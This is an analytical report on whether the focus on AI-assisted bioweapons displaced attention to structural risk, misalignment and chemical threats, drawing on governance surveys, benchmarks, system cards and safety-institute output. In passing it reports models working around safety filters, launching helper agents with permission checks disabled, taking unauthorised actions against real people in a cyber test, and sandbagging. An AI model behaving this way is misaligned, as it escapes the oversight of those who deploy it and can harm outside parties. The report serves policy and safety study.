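The comparison looks different outside the United States. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the European Union and 19 countries, including Britain, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. None is home to a company that trains the most advanced models. The paper examines individual provisions on assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents.

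Among the provisions on risk assessment, 11 covered CBRN weapons and 11 covered loss of control. Twenty-one covered cyber risk, 21 covered fundamental rights, 15 covered threats to democracy, and five covered the concentration of power. Another 29 covered risks in general. A provision could count towards more than one total.

CBRN weapons and loss of control often appear together. For each risk, five of the provisions come from the EU and call for an assessment before a model's release. The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI covers both risks, so in the EU at least, officials who worried about weapons also addressed loss of control.

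Schwab and colleagues found two testing provisions on measuring a model's uplift and four on whether people can stop or override a system. They found only one prohibition on CBRN weapons and none on offensive cyber abilities. Most of the prohibitions in the most serious areas concerned loss of control, but nearly three quarters of those came from the United Arab Emirates, where they rest on ethics guidance rather than binding law.

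These numbers are small, and the method affects them. Schwab and colleagues excluded defence and national security documents, where governments might well put rules about biological weapons. They included documents that addressed CBRN weapons or loss of control even if those documents did not otherwise single out general-purpose AI, an exception they made for no other risk. Comparing those two risks with each other is therefore fairer than comparing either with cyber risk or the concentration of power.

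Even so, these counts are not evidence that biology displaced loss of control. Few provisions addressed either risk, and fewer still were in binding law. The prohibitions were most common where existing law already covered the conduct, as with the protection of children, and officials only had to extend that law to AI.

### Why structural risk is hard to put into a law

In these records, the case for neglect is strongest for structural risk, at least where it concerns the distribution of power. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had already explained in a 2019 essay why policymakers might overlook it. People who look for misuse or an accident tend to see only the last step before the harm, and respond with restrictions on users, better engineering or punishment.

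The causes may go back much further. In the Uber case, a rule against disabling emergency brakes could prevent another identical accident, but other engineers under the same pressure might disable something else. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore wanted social scientists and historians to join the computer scientists, lawyers and ethicists who worked on AI policy. They also wanted governments to consider norms and institutions that change the incentives.

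Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues made a more drastic version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system rebelling or any person misusing one. They start by observing that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create and pass on ideas.

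As AI becomes a cheaper substitute for people in each of these roles, that dependence weakens. A company that replaces its workers gains an advantage over competitors that don't, so even reluctant managers may follow. A government that collects most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to care whether its citizens are educated, healthy or content. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their people. Citizens would lose the bargaining power that comes from being needed, even if they kept the right to vote.

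The losses would also reinforce one another. Owners of AI companies could use their wealth to influence elections, and the governments they helped elect could then remove rules that protected human workers. AI-made media could persuade people to accept the change. An attempt to protect people in one area could fail because they had already lost influence in the others.

The main dispute is whether AI systems that faithfully follow their users' wishes would prevent this. An optimist can argue that such systems would warn people about what was happening and help them agree on limits. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, since each company or state would still lose by holding back alone. A manager whose AI gives honest advice might hear that replacing the workforce is the only way to stay in business. Much depends on whether people could organise a collective response while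 they still had the power to enforce it, and nobody can settle that by testing a model.

### Is biology the reason for the neglect?

If the focus on biology were the main reason structural risk received so little attention, the neglect should have begun or worsened after 2023, been greatest where officials worried most about biology, and affected most kinds of structural risk.

The timing fits poorly with the idea that bioweapons crowded out structural risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe were complaining that structural risk was neglected four years before bioweapons became the leading example of AI risk, so the focus on biology could have made the neglect worse but did not start it. The comparison between countries does not support the idea either. In the countries that Schwab and colleagues studied, CBRN weapons received little attention, and the concentration of power received even less.

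US officials did pay attention to at least one form of structural risk. Reckless competition between developers or states appears in 251 federal documents, far more than weapons do. Some of those documents may mention competition mainly because their drafters wanted the United States to win it, and only 41 describe measures in detail. Still, competition appears in 12 times as many documents as the concentration of power, and a general shortage of attention caused by the focus on biology would not explain that difference.

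A simpler explanation is that nobody in particular is responsible for many structural harms. Hung and colleagues suggest that risks receive more attention when they fit an established category of regulation, as privacy and computer security do. Risks tend to get less attention when the harm is indirect, builds up slowly or has no clear culprit. Power and inequality also raise questions about who should benefit and who should bear the burden, and people disagree about these even when they accept the facts.

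The British evidence supports this. Schwab and colleagues found two provisions in which an authority committed to monitoring the market for AI models rather than the models themselves. Both came from the Competition and Markets Authority, which in 2024 committed to monitoring partnerships between AI companies. It was already responsible for dealing with concentrated markets, so it did not need a new theory of AI risk or a new institution.

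Another explanation is that officials have no test for structural risk. A biologist can check whether a chatbot gives correct advice about growing a virus, and a regulator can then require developers to run the same check. But testing a model won't show whether thousands of companies will use it to replace their workers. A model could pass every safety test and still add to structural risk, because the harm depends on how people compete after its release.

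Governments can measure some structural changes. Kulveit and colleagues, for example, propose tracking the share of a country's income that goes to human workers. Statistics offices already do this, but an official can't tell from a falling share which developer to stop. The framing claim fits structural risk better than the crowding-out claim does. But policymakers were concentrating on the last step before a harm well before 2023, so the focus on biology can at most have reinforced that habit.

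Company interests may matter too. Leading developers have reason to dislike remedies for concentrated power, such as breaking up companies or taxing the profits from automation. They also have far more money for lobbying than the Horizon fellowship had. In 2022, five of the largest technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, together put almost $69 million into federal lobbying, according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of Horizon fellows.

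In the Politico article, Raji argued that even rules meant to prevent catastrophe could serve the largest companies. She expected that only a few developers could afford to comply with a licensing system, which would protect them from smaller competitors. Levine replied that rules for the most advanced models would impose costs on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic but not on smaller ones, because the smaller companies were building less dangerous systems. Who is right depends on where a law sets its threshold. If it applies only to models that are very expensive to train, it exempts small companies until they try to catch up with the leaders.

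*Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers some indirect evidence on the companies' role. It scored 21 laws, policies and voluntary frameworks on how well they dealt with 29 risks. Economic and societal risks scored close to zero, and the companies' own policies had the best coverage of risks from the most advanced models. This is what one would expect if companies chose which risks to take seriously. But a single person assigned the scores, and companies can test their own models more easily than they can change an economy.

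Company interests can't be the whole explanation, because privacy rules are also costly for technology companies but appear in 184 federal documents. Privacy has a long legal tradition, with recognisable victims and agencies that already enforce the rules, and the concentration of power mostly lacks these. The lack of an obvious culprit and an established regulator therefore explains the pattern better than the focus on biological risk does, though company lobbying is plausibly a further cause.

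### The 2026 letter on synthetic DNA

On June 4, 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI were still asking Congress for a law on biology, in an open letter they signed with scientists, national security experts and makers of synthetic DNA. If attention to biology had displaced other subjects in Congress, one might at least expect such a law to have passed already. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a conservative-leaning think tank, organised the letter with the Institute for Progress and presents it in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The national biotechnology commission on which Senator Young served counted 69 signatories (NSCEB, 2026).

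Laboratories can order custom DNA and RNA from commercial suppliers, and someone trying to build a dangerous virus could order pieces of its genetic code the same way. Many suppliers already voluntarily screen orders against lists of dangerous sequences, but a buyer refused by one supplier can try another. The signatories wanted Congress to make screening compulsory and to require suppliers to keep records of what they sold, which could help investigators after an attack.

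A suitable bill already existed. Fortune reported that Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act that February. It would require suppliers to screen orders and customers, with exemptions for clearly harmless material. Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation called the proposal "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial". Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, two of the companies it would regulate, had signed the letter.

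The letter got officials' attention. Later that month Senator Jon Ossoff quoted it when he wrote to the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, about AI and synthetic DNA (Senator Ossoff's office, 2026). But that August, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) still listed congressional gridlock as an obstacle, despite support from both parties and from industry. The executive branch had more success and designed a screening policy for federally funded science. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes this policy and calls on Congress to cover everyone else.

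The proposal was also unusually convenient for AI companies, because it would put the legal duties on DNA suppliers and leave AI developers free to train and release models as before. This fits the suspicion that companies prefer to talk about risks that others would have to reduce. It is equally consistent with sincere concern about biology, since an attacker with excellent advice from a chatbot still needs physical material, which a supplier is well placed to refuse.

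By the summer of 2026, three years of warnings about AI and bioweapons had led to hearings, bills and a rule for scientists with federal funding, but Congress had not made screening compulsory for everyone else. Supporters of wider AI laws therefore have little reason to think that biosecurity laws were passed in place of theirs. They have more reason to worry that Congress did not pass a measure that addressed a clear danger, offered a cheap remedy and had the support of the companies it would regulate. A law on the concentration of power would have none of those advantages.

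## How testing effort was divided between biology and misalignment

A focus on bioweapons is more likely to crowd out other risks in model testing than in Congress, which can take up a bill on loss of control without dropping one on bioweapons. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that testers sometimes have very little time with a model before its release.

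If testing for biological risks took time away from testing for misalignment, misalignment testing should have shrunk or grown more slowly than it otherwise would have. Developers and safety institutes rarely publish how many hours their staff spend on each risk, but they do publish test questions, reports on new models and accounts of their research. Anyone can count these, although each count misses a lot of the work.

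### What public test questions cover

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that developers use to compare models. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined how well six widely used benchmarks cover the four large-scale risks in the EU's code of practice. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions, more than half of them from MMLU, a collection based on academic and professional exams.

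The EU code lists 13 capabilities, such as knowledge of CBRN weapons, and nine tendencies, such as discriminatory bias. Human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions according to which of these each question tested. Three language models labelled the same sample, and the researchers chose the one that best matched the experts, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the whole collection. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies. The code does not specify which capabilities and tendencies contribute to which risk, so Prandi and colleagues decided this themselves and then added up the questions for each risk.

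| Risk | Questions | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% |
| CBRN weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% |
| Cyberattacks | 1,595 | 0.8% |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% |

CBRN weapons have four times as many questions as loss of control, but this gives little support to the share claim because the gap comes almost entirely from which categories the researchers chose to add up. Only 17 of the 3,396 questions counted under CBRN weapons test knowledge of those weapons. Another 1,857 concern a tendency to use abilities harmfully, 1,353 concern lawlessness, and 169 concern the ability to learn new tasks. Nearly all of the 1,857 come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-written questions in which Gemini found none directly about CBRN weapons.

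The total for loss of control is no more reliable. Gemini labelled 813 of the 844 questions as tests of misalignment, but most of these are philosophy exam questions about ethical theories. The other 31 concern autonomy, power-seeking and a model's reasoning about itself. If we drop the loosely related questions on both sides, the order reverses, with 31 questions for loss of control and 17 for CBRN weapons. Both numbers are tiny in a collection of nearly 195,000 questions. No question tests whether a model can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or do AI research.

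The focus on bioweapons also cannot have shaped the questions in five of the six benchmarks, because those date from 2022 or earlier, before bioweapons became the leading example of AI risk. Prandi and colleagues blame hallucination, bias and unreliability, rather than biology, for crowding out other subjects.

They also left out the specialised tests that matter most for both risks. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic use biology tests from SecureBio, and companies often have outside groups such as METR and Apollo run confidential tests.

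In a later paper, *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues sorted 1,188 questions and tasks from 19 public benchmarks under the same four risks and ran them on 18 models. By then there were enough public tests of loss of control to grade models on that risk as well as on CBRN weapons. Because the team picked the benchmarks it thought gave the clearest evidence on each risk, and limited how much each benchmark could contribute, its collection can't show how many tests exist for each risk or how much work went into them.

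### Pages in Anthropic's reports

A developer that releases a leading model usually publishes a report on its tests, often called a "system card". Anthropic's cards are detailed enough to compare over time. The table below begins with Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and ends with its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The *Claude 4.1 System Card*, a short addendum for a smaller update, comes between them.

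The page counts come from the tables of contents, with each section running from its first page to the page before the next section starts. The alignment row includes reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task properly, because Anthropic had moved reward hacking into its alignment section by 2026. The table excludes autonomy tests and pages on model welfare.

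| Subject | Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Opus 4.1, August 2025 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons, mainly biology | 16 pages | 2 pages | 16 pages |
| Cyberattacks | 6 pages | 1 page | 14 pages |
| Alignment, including reward hacking | 43 pages | 6 pages | 49 pages |

All three cards had more than twice as many pages on alignment as on CBRN weapons. Between May 2025 and September 2026, the number of pages on alignment increased slightly, the number on CBRN weapons stayed the same, and the number on cyberattacks more than doubled. Leaving out the pages on reward hacking would make alignment appear to grow from 30 pages to 49, but much of that increase would come from Anthropic's rearrangement of the material.

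Counting named tests would understate how much of the 2025 card covers alignment. Ten biology tests have their own headings, including a trial of whether the model helps people plan to acquire a bioweapon, and cyber has seven such headings. The alignment section is the longest, but it is mostly organised by behaviour, such as blackmail, hidden goals and sabotage, so a count would find almost no named tests there. By 2026, Anthropic had put some of its biology tests under shared headings, so the count no longer works for biology either.

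Anthropic had hired Gryphon's biologists by 2023, but the Opus 4 system card was the first in which it included a detailed alignment assessment. That delay fits the view that biology crowded out misalignment. However, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that Anthropic had also substantially expanded its biology tests by then. The crowding-out view would not lead one to expect Anthropic to add an alignment assessment while doing more on biology.

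The biology tests and the alignment assessment could both grow because the company was growing. Without the biology tests, the alignment assessment might still have come sooner or been longer. Another plausible reason for the delay is that many of the behaviours it covers, such as sabotage or a model's attempt to copy itself to another computer, are hard to observe in a chatbot that only answers questions. They are easier to test once a model can use tools and work by itself over many steps.

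The 2025 card describes one way that work on CBRN weapons used alignment researchers' time. One Anthropic team tested the models for dangerous capabilities and wrote a report, which the Alignment Stress Testing team then reviewed and criticised. The review also covered cyberattacks and autonomy, so only part of that time went to biology.

The alignment pages also count against the framing claim, at least for this company. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers ran automated audits of the model's behaviour, had staff across the company look for problems, and reviewed what the model did during training. If they had simply copied biology tests, they would mostly have given it questions with right and wrong answers. In 2026 they also monitored how Mythos 5.1 behaved when Anthropic's staff used it. Occasionally it worked around a safety filter or started helper agents with their permission checks turned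 off, apparently to finish the user's task. Exam questions would never have revealed this behaviour, which occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs they monitored.

Biology testers also need some of this work. A misaligned model could deliberately do badly on a biology test to seem harmless, which researchers call sandbagging, so a low score is less reassuring without a check for it. The 2026 alignment assessment includes such a check for tests of dangerous capabilities.

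### Other developers tested less

Anthropic did an unusual amount of testing for biological risks. Ho and Berg compared eight companies in June 2025 and counted ten biology tests for Claude Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They judged Google DeepMind's and Meta's tests even less thorough. They found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had tested for biological risks. If those four companies also neglected misalignment, biology testing was probably not the reason.

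OpenAI's reporting on biology did not steadily expand either. According to Ho and Berg, its report on o3 and o4-mini had a substantially shorter biology section than its earlier reports on o1 and o3-mini.

By late 2026, a newer developer was treating loss of control as a standard subject for testing, alongside bioweapons. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers the company's first model with downloadable weights, has separate sections on biological weapons, chemical weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks. As a first report, it can't show a trend.

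### What Britain's safety institute publishes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has no models to sell, so commercial interests should affect its choice of subjects less than they affect an AI company's. AISI listed 97 posts on its blog from February 2024 to 26 October 2026. A post counts as biology, cyber or misalignment in the table only if its title and short summary show that this is its main subject. Misalignment includes loss of control and methods for monitoring or containing AI agents. "Other" covers partnerships, general testing methods, persuasion, safeguards against misuse, and posts about several risks at once. Undated posts are counted in the same year as the posts next to them in the list.

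| Main subject | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 26 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology or chemistry | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Cyber | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Misalignment and loss of control | 1 | 7 | 11 |
| Other | 21 | 26 | 18 |
| All posts | 23 | 33 | 41 |

The share of posts on misalignment rose from 1 in 23 to about 1 in 4. These posts covered subjects such as sabotage, sandbagging and whether AI agents can escape the closed environments where researchers test them. A few posts could go in a different row, such as one on making the institute's test environment more secure, but moving them would not change the pattern.

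Some of the increase in 2026 came from a single incident. During a routine cyber test, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute published an incident report and later a study of why one of the models, Mythos 5, had done this. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cyber tests. Spending on misuse tests like these can therefore help misalignment research, although a biology quiz gives a model far fewer chances to misbehave than a cyber exercise does.

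The low numbers for biology are misleading. In May 2024 the institute described its tests for cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities in one post, which the table counts under "other". The table shows no biology posts for 2025, but *Our 2025 year in review*, by the institute's director (Beaumont, 2025), says that the institute deepened its chemical and biological tests that year and that its biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic exposed dozens of vulnerabilities.

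Sensitive biological work often goes unpublished, because details of what a model knows about pathogens, or of how to get past its filters, could help an attacker. So we can't use the table to compare effort on biology with effort on misalignment. But it does show that published work on misalignment grew at an institute that was also doing more on biology, as happened at Anthropic.

### What one biological test can cost

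*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of whether AI models help beginners do laboratory work. The trial resembles the ideal experiment Karnofsky described, but with a harmless virus in place of a weapon.

The team recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI models. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without some of their usual safety filters. Everyone worked on five tasks, including growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus, which together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants were not taught how to do the tasks, and they had to pick the right materials from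 a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The trial ran for eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions in a secure biology laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Participants attended 37 sessions on average. Together they spent about 22,600 hours there, equal to more than eleven years of full-time work for one person. Hong and colleagues paid them by the hour. Even at the state's minimum wage of $15 an hour, their pay would total about $340,000, not counting the laboratory, materials, staff and bonuses.

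The main result was inconclusive. Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). People with AI models succeeded more often at growing cells, 69% against 55%, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also tended to get further through the steps of each task. In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks combined, the researchers estimated that AI models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a wide plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times.

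The team had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The models were also out of date soon after the trial. Anthropic has since judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Ho and Berg suggest that developers could run physical trials regularly, for example every six months. Under the same assumption about pay, two trials of this size each year would cost at least $680,000 in participants' wages alone.

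How much of this effort would otherwise have gone to misalignment depends on who provided it. Sentinel Bio, one of the funders, supports work on biosecurity and would probably not have spent the money on tests for deception. Another funder, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry body concerned with the safety of advanced AI more generally, so its money could have gone to misalignment. The participants would not otherwise have been testing AI models. But Luca Righetti, one of the two senior authors, was affiliated with METR, which also tests models for risks other than biology, so the two risks do compete for the limited time of people like him.

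### Many tests, poorly explained

Critics object less to the number of biology tests than to how little outsiders can learn from them. Ho and Berg found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models now score close to the maximum on most of the public question sets, so those sets can't measure further progress. Ho and Berg could not work out what the developers had measured in many of the other tests.

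One of their examples is an Anthropic trial in which people wrote plans to acquire a bioweapon, either with help from Claude Opus 4 or with only the internet. Anthropic said that a fivefold improvement would indicate a significant additional risk. The internet group scored 25%, so a fivefold improvement would be 125%, which is possible only if scores can exceed 100%. Anthropic did not give the range of possible scores.

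Reed and colleagues more systematically compared the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a 28-point standard by McCaslin and colleagues for reporting chemical and biological tests. All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria. For instance, no developer gave an example question or a concrete result that would have changed its conclusion about the model's abilities.

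Leaving out human experts' scores can change what a reader concludes. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six tests without saying how well experts do. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, the model had scored higher than the experts on three tests and about the same on the other three.

OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on an easy version of SecureBio's virology test, in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio later used a harder version, in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 outscored o1 by 44% to 35%.

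Developers can reply that details about dangerous abilities might help attackers, and that published questions tend to end up in later models' training data. Ho and Berg partly agree, but point out that some details, such as the range of possible scores, would not help an attacker. Reed and colleagues think a single example question would help readers a great deal, even with the sensitive parts blacked out. The reporting standard also gives developers credit for details they withhold for security reasons if an outside party vouches for them.

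Ho and Berg think Anthropic was largely justified in giving Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards, since weak evidence that a model is dangerous doesn't show that it is safe. The company added the safeguards because, after its tests, it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

This criticism makes the number of biology tests a poor measure of the effort behind them, because a count gives a set of multiple-choice questions the same weight as a laboratory trial, which costs far more to run. Better biology tests could also increase the competition for money and staff, because the physical trials that would answer the sceptics are the most expensive kind.

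Better reporting would take far fewer resources and could help with other risks too. Most points in the reporting standard, such as stating which model version the testers used and whether human graders agreed, apply equally well to tests for deception. The first version covers only chemistry and biology, so misalignment testing will benefit only if misalignment researchers adopt the standard.

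## Chemical weapons, explosives and other threats grouped with biology

The focus on biology may have drawn attention away from the threats that companies group with it under headings such as "CBRN" or "chemical and biological", even if it drew none away from misalignment. One early demonstration of how AI could help weapon makers involved chemicals. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, describe a 2022 experiment in which Urbina and colleagues made simple changes to a model for finding new medicines. In less than six hours, the model generated 40,000 toxic molecules, some of which it predicted to be more toxic than known chemical warfare agents. Making a weapon takes much more than a list of molecules, but the leading example of AI risk a year later was a virus rather than a chemical weapon.

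### The case against a single scenario

Rebecca Hersman used to direct the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson works on biotechnology and AI at a British think tank. They argued in Time magazine in February 2026 that the focus on a lone attacker leaves threats from states and organised groups under-examined. Tests of whether a model helps a beginner are poor evidence of what it would add to a weapons programme that already employs experts.

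Hersman and Nelson also argue that a virus is a poor stand-in for other weapons. The technical steps for making a virus differ from those for making a nerve agent such as sarin, an improvised explosive, or a biological agent that doesn't spread from person to person. A model could do badly on virology questions and still be good at chemistry. They therefore want separate tests for these weapons.

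Their last argument is that someone who asks an AI model about a chemical or explosive attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one, and a company that watches only for pandemics would miss this warning sign. If they are right, even people who care only about pandemics have a reason to watch for chemical attacks. But they give no example of an attacker who moved from chemical weapons to biological ones, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did the reverse, trying biological weapons before it used sarin.

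Hersman and Nelson think companies have backed away from some safety commitments partly because they lack the classified information needed to meet them. Governments, meanwhile, can't see which users behave suspiciously. Hersman and Nelson propose partnerships in which company and government staff with security clearances combine what they know.

### What companies test under the wider headings

The companies' documents largely support the complaint about testing. Raman and colleagues compared how developers' frameworks treat CBRN weapons and found that Google's 2024 framework described the risks only in terms of biological attacks.

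Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) assesses a coding model whose weights anyone can download. Ten of the eleven question sets under the report's "Chemical & Biological" heading are about biology, and the other is a set of 408 multiple-choice questions on chemistry. Meta also tested whether the model could find mistakes in laboratory procedures, but only in biology. Meta's lower danger threshold covers both chemical and biological weapons, while its higher one covers only biological weapons.

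Meta's decision to release the model still seems reasonable. The model answered 64.6% of the chemistry questions correctly, while three other models that anyone could already download scored between 65.9% and 76.5%. One multiple-choice test would be much weaker grounds for releasing a model that scored higher than those already available.

Anthropic sets a threshold for chemical and biological weapons together, but the table summarising its evidence in a February 2026 risk report lists five kinds of test, all biological. Seven months later, its assessment of Mythos 5.1 included some chemistry. Anthropic had experts work with the model on attack scenarios and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights from a world-leading expert). Two chemistry experts rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. The biology experts'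 median rating was 2.

Three people who disagree so widely can't establish whether the model is better at chemistry or biology. More chemistry tests might have settled the question, but all five of Anthropic's automated tests covered biology. Anthropic introduced its newest automated test for expert-level weapons work, an RNA design task, in May 2026, according to *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*.

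OpenAI at first tracked all four CBRN threats. Its revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracked "Biological and Chemical" abilities instead, and the company moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of research topics, as it explained in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, goes back to the CBRN heading.

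OpenAI prioritizes biological tests in that document. The middle of its three risk levels covers help with known biological or chemical threats. A model can reach the top level by helping an expert develop a new threat or by making a biological threat without human help. The only example of a new threat is a biological agent, and there is no matching criterion for a model that makes a chemical weapon by itself.

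None of these thresholds covers explosives, although Hersman and Nelson include them among the threats that companies promised to address at the 2024 summit in Seoul. The small size of such attacks can't fully explain the omission, because OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which a large bomb could cause.

A US testing law could also leave out chemical weapons. Anthropic (2026) proposed that the US government require the largest developers to test for biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. Chemical weapons are not on the list, so under this proposal developers could skip chemistry tests. Anthropic expects the list to change as people learn more about AI's abilities.

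### Did biology displace the other threats?

Practical obstacles explain the limited attention to nuclear and radiological weapons better than competition from biology does. Anthropic set them aside because attackers have more trouble getting the materials than the knowledge. OpenAI makes a similar point about fissile material and specialised equipment, and adds that nobody can fully study the danger without classified information.

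The evidence that biology crowded out chemistry is mixed. Biology gets nearly all the published tests in these documents, which supports the claim that it takes a large share of the attention. But none of the documents describes a chemistry test that a company planned and then dropped in favour of biology. Some of the biology tests come from specialists such as SecureBio, who would probably not have written chemistry tests instead. Chemistry testing also grew in 2026, when Scale AI and the US government's testing institute produced DualChem and Reflection AI gave chemical weapons their own section in its first model report.

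Companies also learn about these threats outside their CBRN tests. Anthropic disclosed in a report on sabotage risk that a model had given small-scale help towards chemical weapons during tests of how it used a computer, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described real misuse in seven areas, including biology and conventional weapons. Chemical weapons were not among them, but the company had included only its most notable cases.

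The gap is also smaller in safeguards than in tests. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, explained the 2025 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 with the example of someone making a virus like COVID. The tests behind them were also mainly biological, but Anthropic aimed the safeguards at chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well. This spillover from work on biology brought some protection against chemical weapons.

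That protection may work poorly against chemical weapons. Anthropic expects a biological attacker to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it worries most about jailbreaks (methods of getting past a model's safeguards) that work reliably on many different questions. If an attacker needed less help with a chemical weapon or a bomb, a jailbreak that worked for one afternoon might be enough. Anthropic's filters also aim to block short requests, but the company is less confident that they would reduce the risk enough if brief help proved valuable.

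Smaller models are another weak point. In February 2026 Anthropic gave lighter safeguards to models it considered less capable, such as Claude Haiku 4.5. If the company relies on biology tests to judge capability, a model that is poor at virology but good at chemistry could get the lighter safeguards.

### Why developers put pandemics first

OpenAI says it prioritizes biological threats because they could be more severe, and Anthropic gives the same reason in more detail. A contagious pathogen could kill so many people that the expected harm is large even if very few people try to use one. Lack of knowledge and skill is also a major obstacle to making such a weapon, so AI could make a real difference. Anthropic thinks a chemical attack would be catastrophic only if the attackers repeated it many times, which would give others a chance to detect them.

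A hypothetical example shows the limits of this reasoning. Suppose AI adds a small yearly chance of a pandemic attack and a much larger chance of a chemical or explosive attack.

| | Pandemic attack | Chemical or explosive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance added by AI | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Deaths if it happens | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Expected deaths per year | 100 | 10 |

The pandemic attack is a thousand times less likely, but its expected harm is ten times as high. This result depends heavily on the 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic attack, which is also the hardest number to estimate. At 1 in 100,000, the two threats would have equal expected harm, and at 1 in a million, the chemical or explosive attack would have ten times as much as the pandemic attack. No existing test can tell these chances apart. Anthropic finds it hard to infer from its test scores how much a model would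 help a real attacker over several months.

Even if the numbers in the table are right, a company can't use them alone to decide which test to run next. Suppose it has ten biology tests and no chemistry test. An eleventh biology test might prevent 0.5% of expected pandemic deaths, or 0.5 deaths a year. A first chemistry test might prevent 10% of the deaths from smaller attacks, or one a year. The company should then choose the chemistry test, even though pandemics are ten times as harmful overall. If Hersman and Nelson are right about rehearsals, and catching chemical attackers also prevented 1% of pandemic attacks, the chemistry test would prevent two deaths a year.

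The developers' reason therefore justifies more work on biology than on chemistry, but not leaving chemistry almost untested. Anthropic's argument about detection also holds only if somebody is looking for the smaller attacks. The police already do this, but they can't normally see what a suspect has asked a chatbot.

The choice of advisers may also matter. Anthropic set its priorities after consulting experts from SecureBio and Deloitte, which both helped build its biology tests. These experts may well be right about pandemics, but biology specialists are less likely to notice gaps in the work on chemistry.

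### Is the whole threat overstated?

Mauroni replied to Hersman and Nelson that an AI model's help would not necessarily lead to a usable biological weapon, and that such an attack is improbable. Even if a model without safeguards gave an angry loner all the published information on a biological weapon, he argues, the loner would still have to turn it into something that worked. Using a 2005 study by Milton Leitenberg, Mauroni divides the job into obtaining the right strain, handling it, growing it, storing it while scaling up production, and dispersing it. He accepts that AI could help with the middle steps but sees the first and last as big obstacles.

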